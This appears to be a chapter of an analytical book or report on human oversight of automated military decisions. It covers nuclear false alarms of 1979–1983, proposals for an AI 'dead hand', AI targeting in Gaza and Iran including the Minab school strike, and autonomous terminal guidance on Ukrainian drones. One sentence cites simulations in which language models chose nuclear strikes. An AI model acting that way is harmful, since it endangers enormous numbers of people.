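On the morning of 9 November 1979, NORAD's display showed a mass attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. A simulated attack had passed from a test into the live warning system. The other command posts received the same false picture. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) notes that the false attack had the pattern of an all-out strike on American command centres, bombers and missiles, so the operators could not dismiss it as random noise.

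Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Jimmy Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed details that a real attack could not have produced. The satellites were working but showed no launches, and the radars showed no missiles from submarines. Officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes. Meanwhile, NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him.

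Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but other accounts disagree. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says that bomber crews boarded their planes. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that crews of the land-based Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning. According to a later National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the missiles appeared on the screens, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown had reason to reassure the president, so his account may be incomplete.

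### June 1980: a failed chip

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles. The count soon jumped to 200. In less than two minutes SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, as its instructions required after any indication of an attack. NORAD's staff told SAC by telephone that they saw nothing. Twelve minutes after SAC's first alarm, the Pentagon's screen also showed 200 missiles, followed by 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

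The satellites and radars again showed nothing. The numbers also differed between command posts and did not follow the sequence of a plausible attack. Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. But ending the alert took 33 minutes, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter. The Pentagon's duty officer had called a threat assessment conference partly to close the matter. Under standing procedures, that conference triggered preparations to launch the Pacific commander's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

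The cause was a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so the staff could not see what they were sending. On 6 June, technicians trying to find the fault ran the system in the same configuration, which set off another false alarm. SAC's crews started their engines again and stood down after 17 minutes.

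Gates recounted that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told in a 3 a.m. phone call that 250 missiles were on their way. In a second call, he heard that the number was 2,200. A minute before he intended to telephone Carter, he learned in a third call that the other warning systems showed no launches. Gates placed this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 1980. June fits better because the November alarm took place later in the morning.

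### September 1983: Petrov's judgement

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in a bunker near Moscow, checking warnings from a new satellite system. His screen indicated an American missile launch and then four more, with the alert's reliability marked "highest". Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that the satellite's infrared sensors had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds over a Montana missile base as rocket exhaust.

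Petrov had less independent evidence than the Americans. In an interview for BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he said that a separate group of observers had registered no missiles, but that he was instructed to rely on the computer. Ground radars could not yet confirm the attack, because they gave only about 15 minutes' warning of a missile's arrival. Petrov was suspicious because the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks so easily. He also reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction, though he later put the odds that the alert was false at 50-50. After 23 minutes nothing had landed, and he knew he was right.

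The computer probably sent the alarm Petrov received up the chain of command automatically, and at least three more command centres would have assessed it. Soviet forces were also organised to retaliate after absorbing an attack. On a warning alone, the leadership could have issued a preliminary command to prepare the forces, but a launch would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The popular account, in which Petrov alone kept the alarm from leaders who would otherwise have retaliated, therefore probably overstates his role. He made a sound judgement under pressure and helped to stop the alarm early, but nobody knows what would have happened if he had confirmed it.

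### Did people prevent war?

Brown told Carter that "human safeguards" had worked, and Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war in June 1980. But the GAO, Congress's audit office, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same alarms could have had worse results if they had come during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

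A few successes are weak evidence of how often people would fail. Forden counts four serious incidents, including a Norwegian research rocket in 1995 that looked to Russian radar crews like a missile from an American submarine. Even if officers failed to catch 53 per cent of such alarms, they would have a 5 per cent chance of catching four in a row. The sample is also biased, because a failure might have left nobody to study it, so survivors would see a record of successes whether the officers had been reliable or lucky.

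In 1979 and 1980 the officers needed independent sensors to judge whether an alarm was real. False alarms caused all four threat assessment conferences in an 18-month period, a rate of about 2.7 a year. Suppose the chance of a real attack was 1 in 1,000 each year and the sensors were certain to detect it. Then about one in 2,700 alarms that reached a threat assessment conference would be real. If a second sensor wrongly confirmed only 1 in 10,000 false alarms, the odds that an alarm confirmed by both sensors was real would be nearly four to one.

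The calculation assumes the two sensors fail independently. A fault in the computer that combines their data can corrupt the data from both, so it mattered that officers could check the original readings. A simple program that required satellites and radars to agree would also have rejected the American alarms. Human judgement added more in 1983, when Petrov questioned the only sensor system that had reported an attack. But his rule of thumb depended on the small number of missiles reported. Forden thinks a reflection that looked like hundreds of launches might have led to a Soviet attack, although the Soviet plan to wait for explosions makes that less likely.

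People also helped cause the American alarms. They ran a test on the live system in 1979, and their search for the faulty chip caused the alarm of 6 June 1980. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) blamed procedural errors and weak software checks on outgoing messages. NORAD responded by setting up a $16 million test site, separate from the live system, and a display of what it was sending to other command posts. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the bomber crews.

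### Perimeter and an American "dead hand"

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them and cut their links to the missile forces before they ordered retaliation. In the 1980s they built Perimeter, a system for retaliating even if that happened. According to the National Security Archive, it worked under specified conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

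Perimeter was therefore semi-automatic. The officers were in the loop for launching the command rockets, but the missile launches that followed needed no further decision by the leadership. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely, since leaders who expected retaliation even if they were killed had less reason to act on an uncertain warning. But Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, was uneasy that the system relied on so much automation and so few people.

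In a 2019 article in the online journal War on the Rocks, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an artificial intelligence system that would detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces according to responses chosen in advance. They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving the president less time to understand an attack, decide and give orders. An enemy might therefore expect to destroy the American command system before it could respond. Under their proposal, the president would authorise limits beforehand but could be out of the loop when the missiles launched.

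Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, said that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause before using AI. One problem is the lack of data. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in 2025 that nobody knows what training data for a surprise nuclear attack would look like. AI often performs badly in situations unlike its training data, and engineers could not test it on real examples of such an attack.

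An automated response would also have to be very reliable. Once an enemy has launched, retaliation saves lives only if it destroys weapons that the enemy has not yet used. If retaliation would save one million people in a real attack and a mistaken launch would kill 100 million, then under the rule for air defence crews in the previous section, the system should launch only if it is more than 99 per cent certain that an attack is real. The four-to-one odds above correspond to about 79 per cent certainty. Lowther and McGiffin could reply that this calculation leaves out the attacks that the system would deter. But if submarines can retaliate later, an enemy already has reason to expect a response, and a faster response adds less deterrence. Their case is strongest if an attack could also stop the president or a successor from sending orders to the submarines. More survivable communications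 would address that problem without automating the decision.

### What current policy covers

A policy can keep people in control of a launch while letting AI shape the warning they act on. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review covers both the warning and the launch, committing the United States to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for positive human actions in carrying out a president's decision. This provision is a statement of policy and does not ban any particular system.

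On 16 November 2024, Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. Their statement covers the decision but not the software that might inform it, and it includes no means of verification.

The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025 with resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution, which does not bind states, calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Analysts at RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute, noted that every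 nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

A vote against the resolution does not prove that a country plans to automate its nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France jointly promised in 2022 to maintain human control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to the Trump administration's pursuit of dominance in AI.

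Later statements in 2026 did not bind the nuclear-armed states either. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reported that India told the UN in October that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In December, ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reported that 75 countries at a review conference for the treaty banning nuclear weapons had called for full human control and warned about AI in nuclear command. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the conference. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired in February.

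The Pentagon plans to connect nuclear command to a wider network that uses AI to organise and analyse information. This is one of the five lines of effort in its strategy for joint command and control, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). The plan does not hand launch decisions to AI, although the same paper cites simulated crises in which language models chose nuclear strikes. AI might help warning crews by filtering out misleading signals or comparing sensor data faster, which would give leaders more time.

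Analysis of an enemy's intentions is harder to check. Scharre describes VRYAN, a Soviet system of the 1980s for detecting signs of an American surprise attack, such as growing stocks in blood banks. Intelligence officers had an incentive to file reports, even meaningless ones, so the system received bad data. If a modern system gave a 70 per cent chance of attack, a president could not easily tell whether that number was right. With direct access to the satellite and radar readings, officers could check the warning independently, as they did in 1979 and 1980.

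### Giving up launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before the warheads land. A country that gave it up would wait for confirmation, usually a nuclear explosion, before retaliating. Leaders could then have hours or days to decide if enough weapons and communications survived. A false alarm could still cause fear and put forces on alert, but no missile would launch because of it.

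The United States developed a "launch under attack" option in the late 1970s. Blair argued that it weakened an older safeguard, the need to confirm that an attack was in progress or had occurred. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review says that the country can launch during an attack but does not rely on doing so for a credible response. A president could thus stop planning for a rapid launch without changing any hardware. De-alerting is a stronger measure that physically changes the missiles so that crews need hours or days to prepare them for launch. India supports de-alerting, and some American campaigners want it for the Minuteman force.

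Critics object that waiting to launch could weaken deterrence. The United States keeps its land-based missiles in 400 silos at known locations, and an enemy that expected the missiles to stay there during an attack might be more willing to strike them. De-alerting is also dangerous in a crisis because each side could fear that the other would return its missiles to alert first. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, uses Hart and Goldwater's findings to reject the claim that false warnings nearly led the United States to war. He considers the danger from false alarms a poor reason to give up land-based missiles.

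The objection is stronger against de-alerting than against a decision to stop planning for rapid launch. If the missiles stay ready, an enemy cannot be sure that the president will wait, and the submarines can still retaliate. But other countries would find that decision hard to verify, and a president could reverse it during a crisis. De-alerting is easier to verify and harder to reverse, but if an attack came, the country might lose land-based missiles it could otherwise have launched.

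## AI-assisted target selection in Gaza and Iran

Officers who choose targets for an air campaign usually have far more time than an air defence crew or a leader warned of a nuclear attack, because buildings don't move and can be studied for days or even years. But a strike can't be undone, so the officers have to find any mistake beforehand. Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran both used decision-support systems to prepare targets faster, and both militaries say that the software only assists people. Insiders in both countries have since described approvals in which reviewers had too little time or information to notice that a target was wrong.

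### From raw data to a ranked target

The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir makes for the US military, is the best documented of these systems. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explained the current version at a Palantir conference in March 2026, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) summarises his account.

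Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield. A photograph, an intercept and an old database entry can appear under a single point on a map. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about the project, compared it on Democracy Now! to Google Earth for war, with white dots that carry details such as an object's coordinates, its elevation and whether it is friendly or hostile.

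Each dot also needs a label. Computer vision can help label a truck or launcher that has just appeared by comparing its shape in an image with examples that people have labelled. For a building that has been on file for years, the label may be the category that an analyst typed in long ago. A commander can then ask for all targets of one kind, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and the software ranks them by importance. It also proposes which unit should attack, with what weapon and from what direction. After the strike, it processes the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes.

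Anthropic's language model Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. (Anthropic has since lost its military work in a dispute with the Pentagon.) Klare writes that the combined system could generate and rank target lists. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Claude itself had a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents while Maven suggested targets.

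People can review a target at several points. Former officials told Albergotti that for targets planned in advance, military lawyers examine the list and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. A reviewer's ability to find errors depends on the information they see.

| Stage | What a person can check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts update a site's record | Whether new images and reports fit the record | Evidence stored in an unconnected database |
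| Target developers prepare the file | Whether the category, coordinates and weapon fit together | A wrong category that the whole file repeats |
| Lawyers and commanders approve the target | Whether the attack is lawful and useful, given the file | Anything missing from the file |
| Reviewers look again shortly before the strike | Whether the site has changed | A change, if they have no recent image to compare |

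### Lavender and the 20-second review

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham of an Israeli system called Lavender. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said that Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Engineers had trained it on data about known members. The software then searched everyone else's data for similar features, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones and addresses.

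A human still has to set the score above which the army treats a person as a militant. The sources said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. The number kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative, which at times was broad enough to include police officers and civil defence workers.

About two weeks into the war, according to the sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand. They judged that Lavender had correctly marked 90 per cent of them, and the army then approved sweeping use of its lists. If the same 10 per cent error rate held for all 37,000 marked people, about 3,700 of them had only a loose connection to an armed group or none at all.

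As with Patriot in 2003, real targets were rare, so even a system that was right about nearly everyone could make 3,700 mistakes. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so that would mean Lavender wrongly marked only about one in 600 people who were not militants. If a looser definition had doubled the mistakes without finding more militants, mistakes would have risen from 10 to 18 per cent of the list.

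A sample of 300 people would measure the error rate to within three or four percentage points, so the sample's size matters less than the evidence the staff compared the scores with. If they relied on the same phone records as the software, they would have counted some of its errors as correct. The result would also have stopped applying once commanders changed the definition.

One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each marked person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so any woman on the list was there by mistake, and a reviewer could recognise her by her voice in a recording. The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the software had chosen the person, and the same officer said that a human added only a stamp of approval.

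Listening for a man's voice can only catch the mistake of marking a woman. The sources said that Lavender also marked militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. Many of these people would be men, as would most of the police officers and civil defence workers, so the voice check would miss them, and 20 seconds is not enough to find out how someone got a phone.

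The reviews were short because there were so many files. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At 10 minutes each, they take more than 6,000 hours, or about 770 shifts, which roughly 26 reviewers could cover in a month without a day off. A large army could find that many reviewers, but the sources said the army now wanted to attack thousands of junior members who did not seem worth individual investigation. Before the war, it had reserved this kind of attack at home for senior commanders, whom officers investigated individually.

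The deadline was shorter once the army had approved a name. Separate tracking software, which the sources called "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when a marked man entered his family home. Officers might bomb the house hours later, sometimes without checking that he was still there. They estimated how many civilians a strike would kill by taking the number of residents before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left. A house with ten residents in a half-empty district counted as five people, even if all ten had stayed. The officers did not watch the house to make this estimate, so the person approving the strike would have seen a precise number that was not based on current observation.

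The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the conditions of international law and the military's own directives.

The military confirms that the system exists but disputes how officers used it. Nobody independent has published an inspection of the software, its scores or the sample behind the 90 per cent figure. It is also unknown how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked because of Lavender, or how many officers worked at the pace the source described. The similar accounts of six people who served in different posts are substantial evidence that officers rushed approvals, but weaker evidence for the exact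 figures, which may describe only certain units or weeks.

### Maven in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, found that the campaign hit more sites in its opening days than other recent American or Israeli campaigns had, including the one in Gaza, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

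Senior officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons for them. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, said AI tools sifted data in seconds so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react. He also said people kept final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

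The time available to check a target depended on whether it could move. A mobile missile launcher can drive away within minutes, but fixed targets such as naval bases could be checked in advance because the United States chose when to start the war. If an analyst needed an hour to check each of the first day's 1,000 targets against recent images, 25 analysts could have finished in five eight-hour days. But officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for completing the list. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, said that rushing to hit planned targets is different from responding to an attack without time to plan.

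### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, were calling parents to collect their children when missiles struck. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had once been part of the base. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total at between 157 and 168. Some Iranian state media figures are higher. Eight munitions experts who watched a video of the attack said it appeared to show a Tomahawk, a cruise missile used by the US Navy, hitting a building near the school (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

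Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

Data from the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the school building as a military target, and CENTCOM used that data to create coordinates for the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a New York Times report. An analyst had noticed and recorded the changes in 2019. The analyst used a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting. The official database dates from the 1980s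 and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

The New York Times also reported that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial pictures, because an image from about 2019 should have shown the fence and the playground. The officials' images may have been older than reported or less clear, or they may have shown the changes but nobody recognised a school.

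#### Warnings about old data

In July 2026, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had carried alerts about out-of-date intelligence on Iranian sites. According to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*, the alerts said that the targets "needed to be re-vetted". Senior commanders approved the targets anyway, and two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The sources also said this decision contributed directly to the strike on the Iranian school.

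Much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old. Citing CNN, Aydogan (2026) reported in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that analysts could not update every record before the strikes began, so they started with mobile and more threatening targets and left most fixed sites unverified. That order makes sense if the aim is to hit the target, since a launcher's position goes out of date much sooner than a building's. It gives civilians less protection, because a building's use can change completely while its location stays the same.

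Target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, is optional under American doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether CENTCOM carried it out. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was also optional, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff who did this work across the Pentagon by about 90 per cent. CENTCOM's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. Wes Bryant, a former official in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that the cuts had halted updates to the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, which the office already knew were out of date.

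#### How far AI was responsible

The earliest accounts blamed people. Officials told the New York Times in March that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology. Albergotti's sources said analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the targeting database. They said the compound had probably been on a target list that the military compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets.

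Bloomberg's later investigation, based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, attributed a larger role to AI. Officials said that Maven had the school's site under its old military classification and recommended it as a target for the first day. They also said that some CENTCOM personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

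These accounts are compatible if people misclassified the site, Maven ranked it using that classification, and people then approved it. Klare's description of an "AI-generated target list" also fits if it means a ranking of sites already on file. NDTV's headline, which puts an AI "kill chain" behind the strike, goes beyond what the officials established. No public evidence shows that software found the site by itself or attacked it without approval. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026), but he was not reporting a finding of the inquiry.

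The record would have been wrong even without Maven. But the software may have made the mistake more likely to lead to a strike, either by helping CENTCOM prepare more targets than its analysts could verify or by giving staff reason to think something else was checking the data. The second effect would be a form of automation bias. Nobody outside the inquiry can yet say how much either effect mattered.

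#### What the Pentagon has published

The Pentagon had released no findings by late October 2026. NPR confirmed that a preliminary internal investigation had concluded in March that the United States was responsible for the strike. President Donald Trump, however, at first blamed Iran and said in July that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what happened. That month, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had held off on ordering the review while the investigation was with a military command.

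By October, the Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike had been nearly complete for months, officials told Bloomberg, and Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. It had accepted responsibility in less than a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

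In its published conclusions, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, a failure it said "went beyond negligence". Human Rights Watch (2026) had argued in March that the preliminary findings could not "be boiled down to a blameless mistake". However, nearly everything known about the causes inside the American targeting system comes from unnamed officials, who may have reasons to blame another office, a contractor or a machine.

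### What an approver can see

Suppose a target list contains *E* errors. If *v* is the share of those errors that show up in the information on the reviewer's screen, and *c* is the share of the visible ones that the reviewer catches, then

*errors remaining = E × (1 − v × c)*

More time improves *c*, but it improves *v* only if the reviewer uses it to look elsewhere. The formula gives the following results for a list with ten wrong targets.

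| | Hasty reviewer, who catches half the visible errors | Careful reviewer, who catches 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| One error in ten is visible | 9.5 remain | 9.1 remain |
| Eight errors in ten are visible | 6 remain | 2.8 remain |

A hasty reviewer with good information does better than a careful one who sees only the data the system used. Adding reviewers does not help if they all read the same file. If a lawyer, a targeting officer and a commander all approve a site because the database lists it as a naval base, they are relying on one judgement, which an analyst may have made ten years earlier. In the Minab case, a recent photograph or an internet search would have given reviewers an independent check, as satellites and radars did for the early warning officers of 1979 and 1980.

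If the sources are right, officers in Gaza had too little time and too little information to review targets properly. They had 20 seconds for each and did not have to check the reasons for its score, so a man marked because of a second-hand phone would have looked much like any other target. In Minab, the missing information was probably the bigger problem. Albergotti notes that reviewers looking at an outdated file had little reason to doubt it. Another hour with the same file might not have changed that.

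The commanders who approved the Iranian targets did have some warning, however. An alert that a record is ten years old does not show that the site is a school, but it is evidence that the file is unreliable. The commanders could have delayed some strikes on fixed sites until analysts had looked at new images, without having to understand Maven or challenge its ranking. By CNN's account, they declined to do so. The failure in Minab was therefore partly one of command, because a person in the loop had both the authority and a reason to stop.

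### The case for faster targeting

Militaries argue that these systems free people from clerical work. Stanley said that commanders once had to consult eight or nine systems and can now go from identifying a target to attacking it in one. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut hours of work to minutes. If software cuts the preparation of a file from three hours to ten minutes, an analyst could spend an hour checking it and still finish in less than half the old time.

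An army can also spend the saved time on more targets. The published figures from Iran show how many sites American forces hit and how quickly, but do not show that anyone spent longer on each review. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the British institute Chatham House, warned that approval could become "a mere formality". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, supports military AI but sees the same risk. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career. In 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. If software speeds up targeting while the profession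 shrinks, there may be nobody left with the skill to check the results.

The Minab case lends some support to the claim about accuracy. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can compare far more images and documents than a team of analysts can. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts want software to automatically compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Such a tool could expose a larger share of errors than a tired reviewer could.

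A check on targets would help only if its data came from outside the targeting database and commanders acted on what it found. Commanders had already approved targets despite alerts about the targets' age. An automatic stop would be a stronger design. The software would not send a fixed site for approval if the latest image was older than a set limit, unless a named officer accepted the risk in writing. This would cause little delay when the target is a building, but it would be a poor rule for a launcher that is about to move.

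There is little public evidence of how accurate the systems are. The 90 per cent figure for Lavender comes from anonymous sources describing an internal check. US officials told Bloomberg that the accuracy of Project Maven's image recognition can fall below 30 per cent in some conditions, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. Neither number shows whether people make fewer mistakes with the software than without it. To support the claim that they do, the Pentagon would have to publish how many of its 13,000 targets in Iran were misidentified and compare that rate with an earlier campaign's, but it has released no such figures.

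## Drones that lose their radio link in Ukraine

A drone pilot in Ukraine usually has minutes to decide on an attack, far longer than an air defence crew gets, and sees the target through a camera on the weapon. But the pilot depends on a radio link that often fails in the last few hundred metres of the flight. Ukraine and Russia have both responded with software that can complete the attack without the pilot. Once the link is lost, nobody can call the drone off.

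### Why the link fails near the target

The most common strike weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small four-rotor aircraft that flies up to 1.5 kg of explosive into its target. It sends video to the pilot's goggles over one radio link and receives steering commands over another. The pilot cannot see where the drone is going if the video link fails, and can still watch but not steer if the command link fails.

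A jammer transmits noise on the drone's frequencies. In open air, radio power falls with the square of the distance, so if a pilot 10 km from the drone and a jammer 300 m from it transmit at equal power, the jammer's signal is about 1,100 times stronger at the drone. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach roughly 200 to 300 m, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an interview-based study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Even without a jammer, hills and buildings can block both of the drone's radio links as it descends.

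Jajcay (2025), who spent six months on a Ukrainian drone team, reports in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* that about 43 per cent of the team's sorties hit the intended target. Enemy jamming ended 31 per cent, unannounced jamming by his own side another 3 per cent, and interference from other drones at least 3 per cent. These figures cover only one team, though Jajcay was not selling a product.

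The team needed about 15 minutes from request to strike in good conditions, so quicker reactions would not have saved most of the sorties lost to jamming. Jamming makes the link delay unlimited, so a person cannot intervene however long the decision window is. Reaction time matters more against a moving vehicle because, CSIS reports, the signal can arrive two or three seconds late.

### What the pilot decides

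Terminal guidance lets the pilot decide what to strike before the link fails. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, the pilot first flies the drone to the area. If jamming interrupts the flight, a cruise control holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming. The pilot then searches the video feed for a target, confirms it by eye and locks on. The software steers the drone into the target, and the pilot can make small corrections for as long as the link lasts.

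Simple tracking software follows a patch of pixels and can lose a truck that drives into shadow. According to Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module for roughly $70 that recognises the truck itself. Software that can find a truck again after it passes under trees can almost find one that no pilot has chosen. Smith argues in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that the gap between these two abilities is narrower than most policymakers have wanted to admit.

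| Drone | Who chooses the target | Who steers at the end | Can a person call it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled FPV | Pilot | Pilot, if the link holds | Until the link fails |
| FPV with terminal guidance | Pilot | Software | Until the link fails |
| Fibre-optic FPV | Pilot | Pilot | Until impact, unless the cable breaks |
| Drone that searches for targets | Software, within an area and target type that people set | Software | Only while a link remains |

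### Drones that search for their own targets

The best-documented candidate for the last row is the Hornet, a fixed-wing drone from the American company Perennial Autonomy that Ukraine uses against supply routes. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) summarises the Ukrainian defence ministry's June 2026 explanation of how AI guides its mid-range drones. An operator flies the drone to a designated grid square, where onboard software takes over. The software compares the camera's view with patterns it has learned, marks a target and puts the drone into a dive. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026) adds that the software locks on automatically once it identifies the designated kind of equipment.

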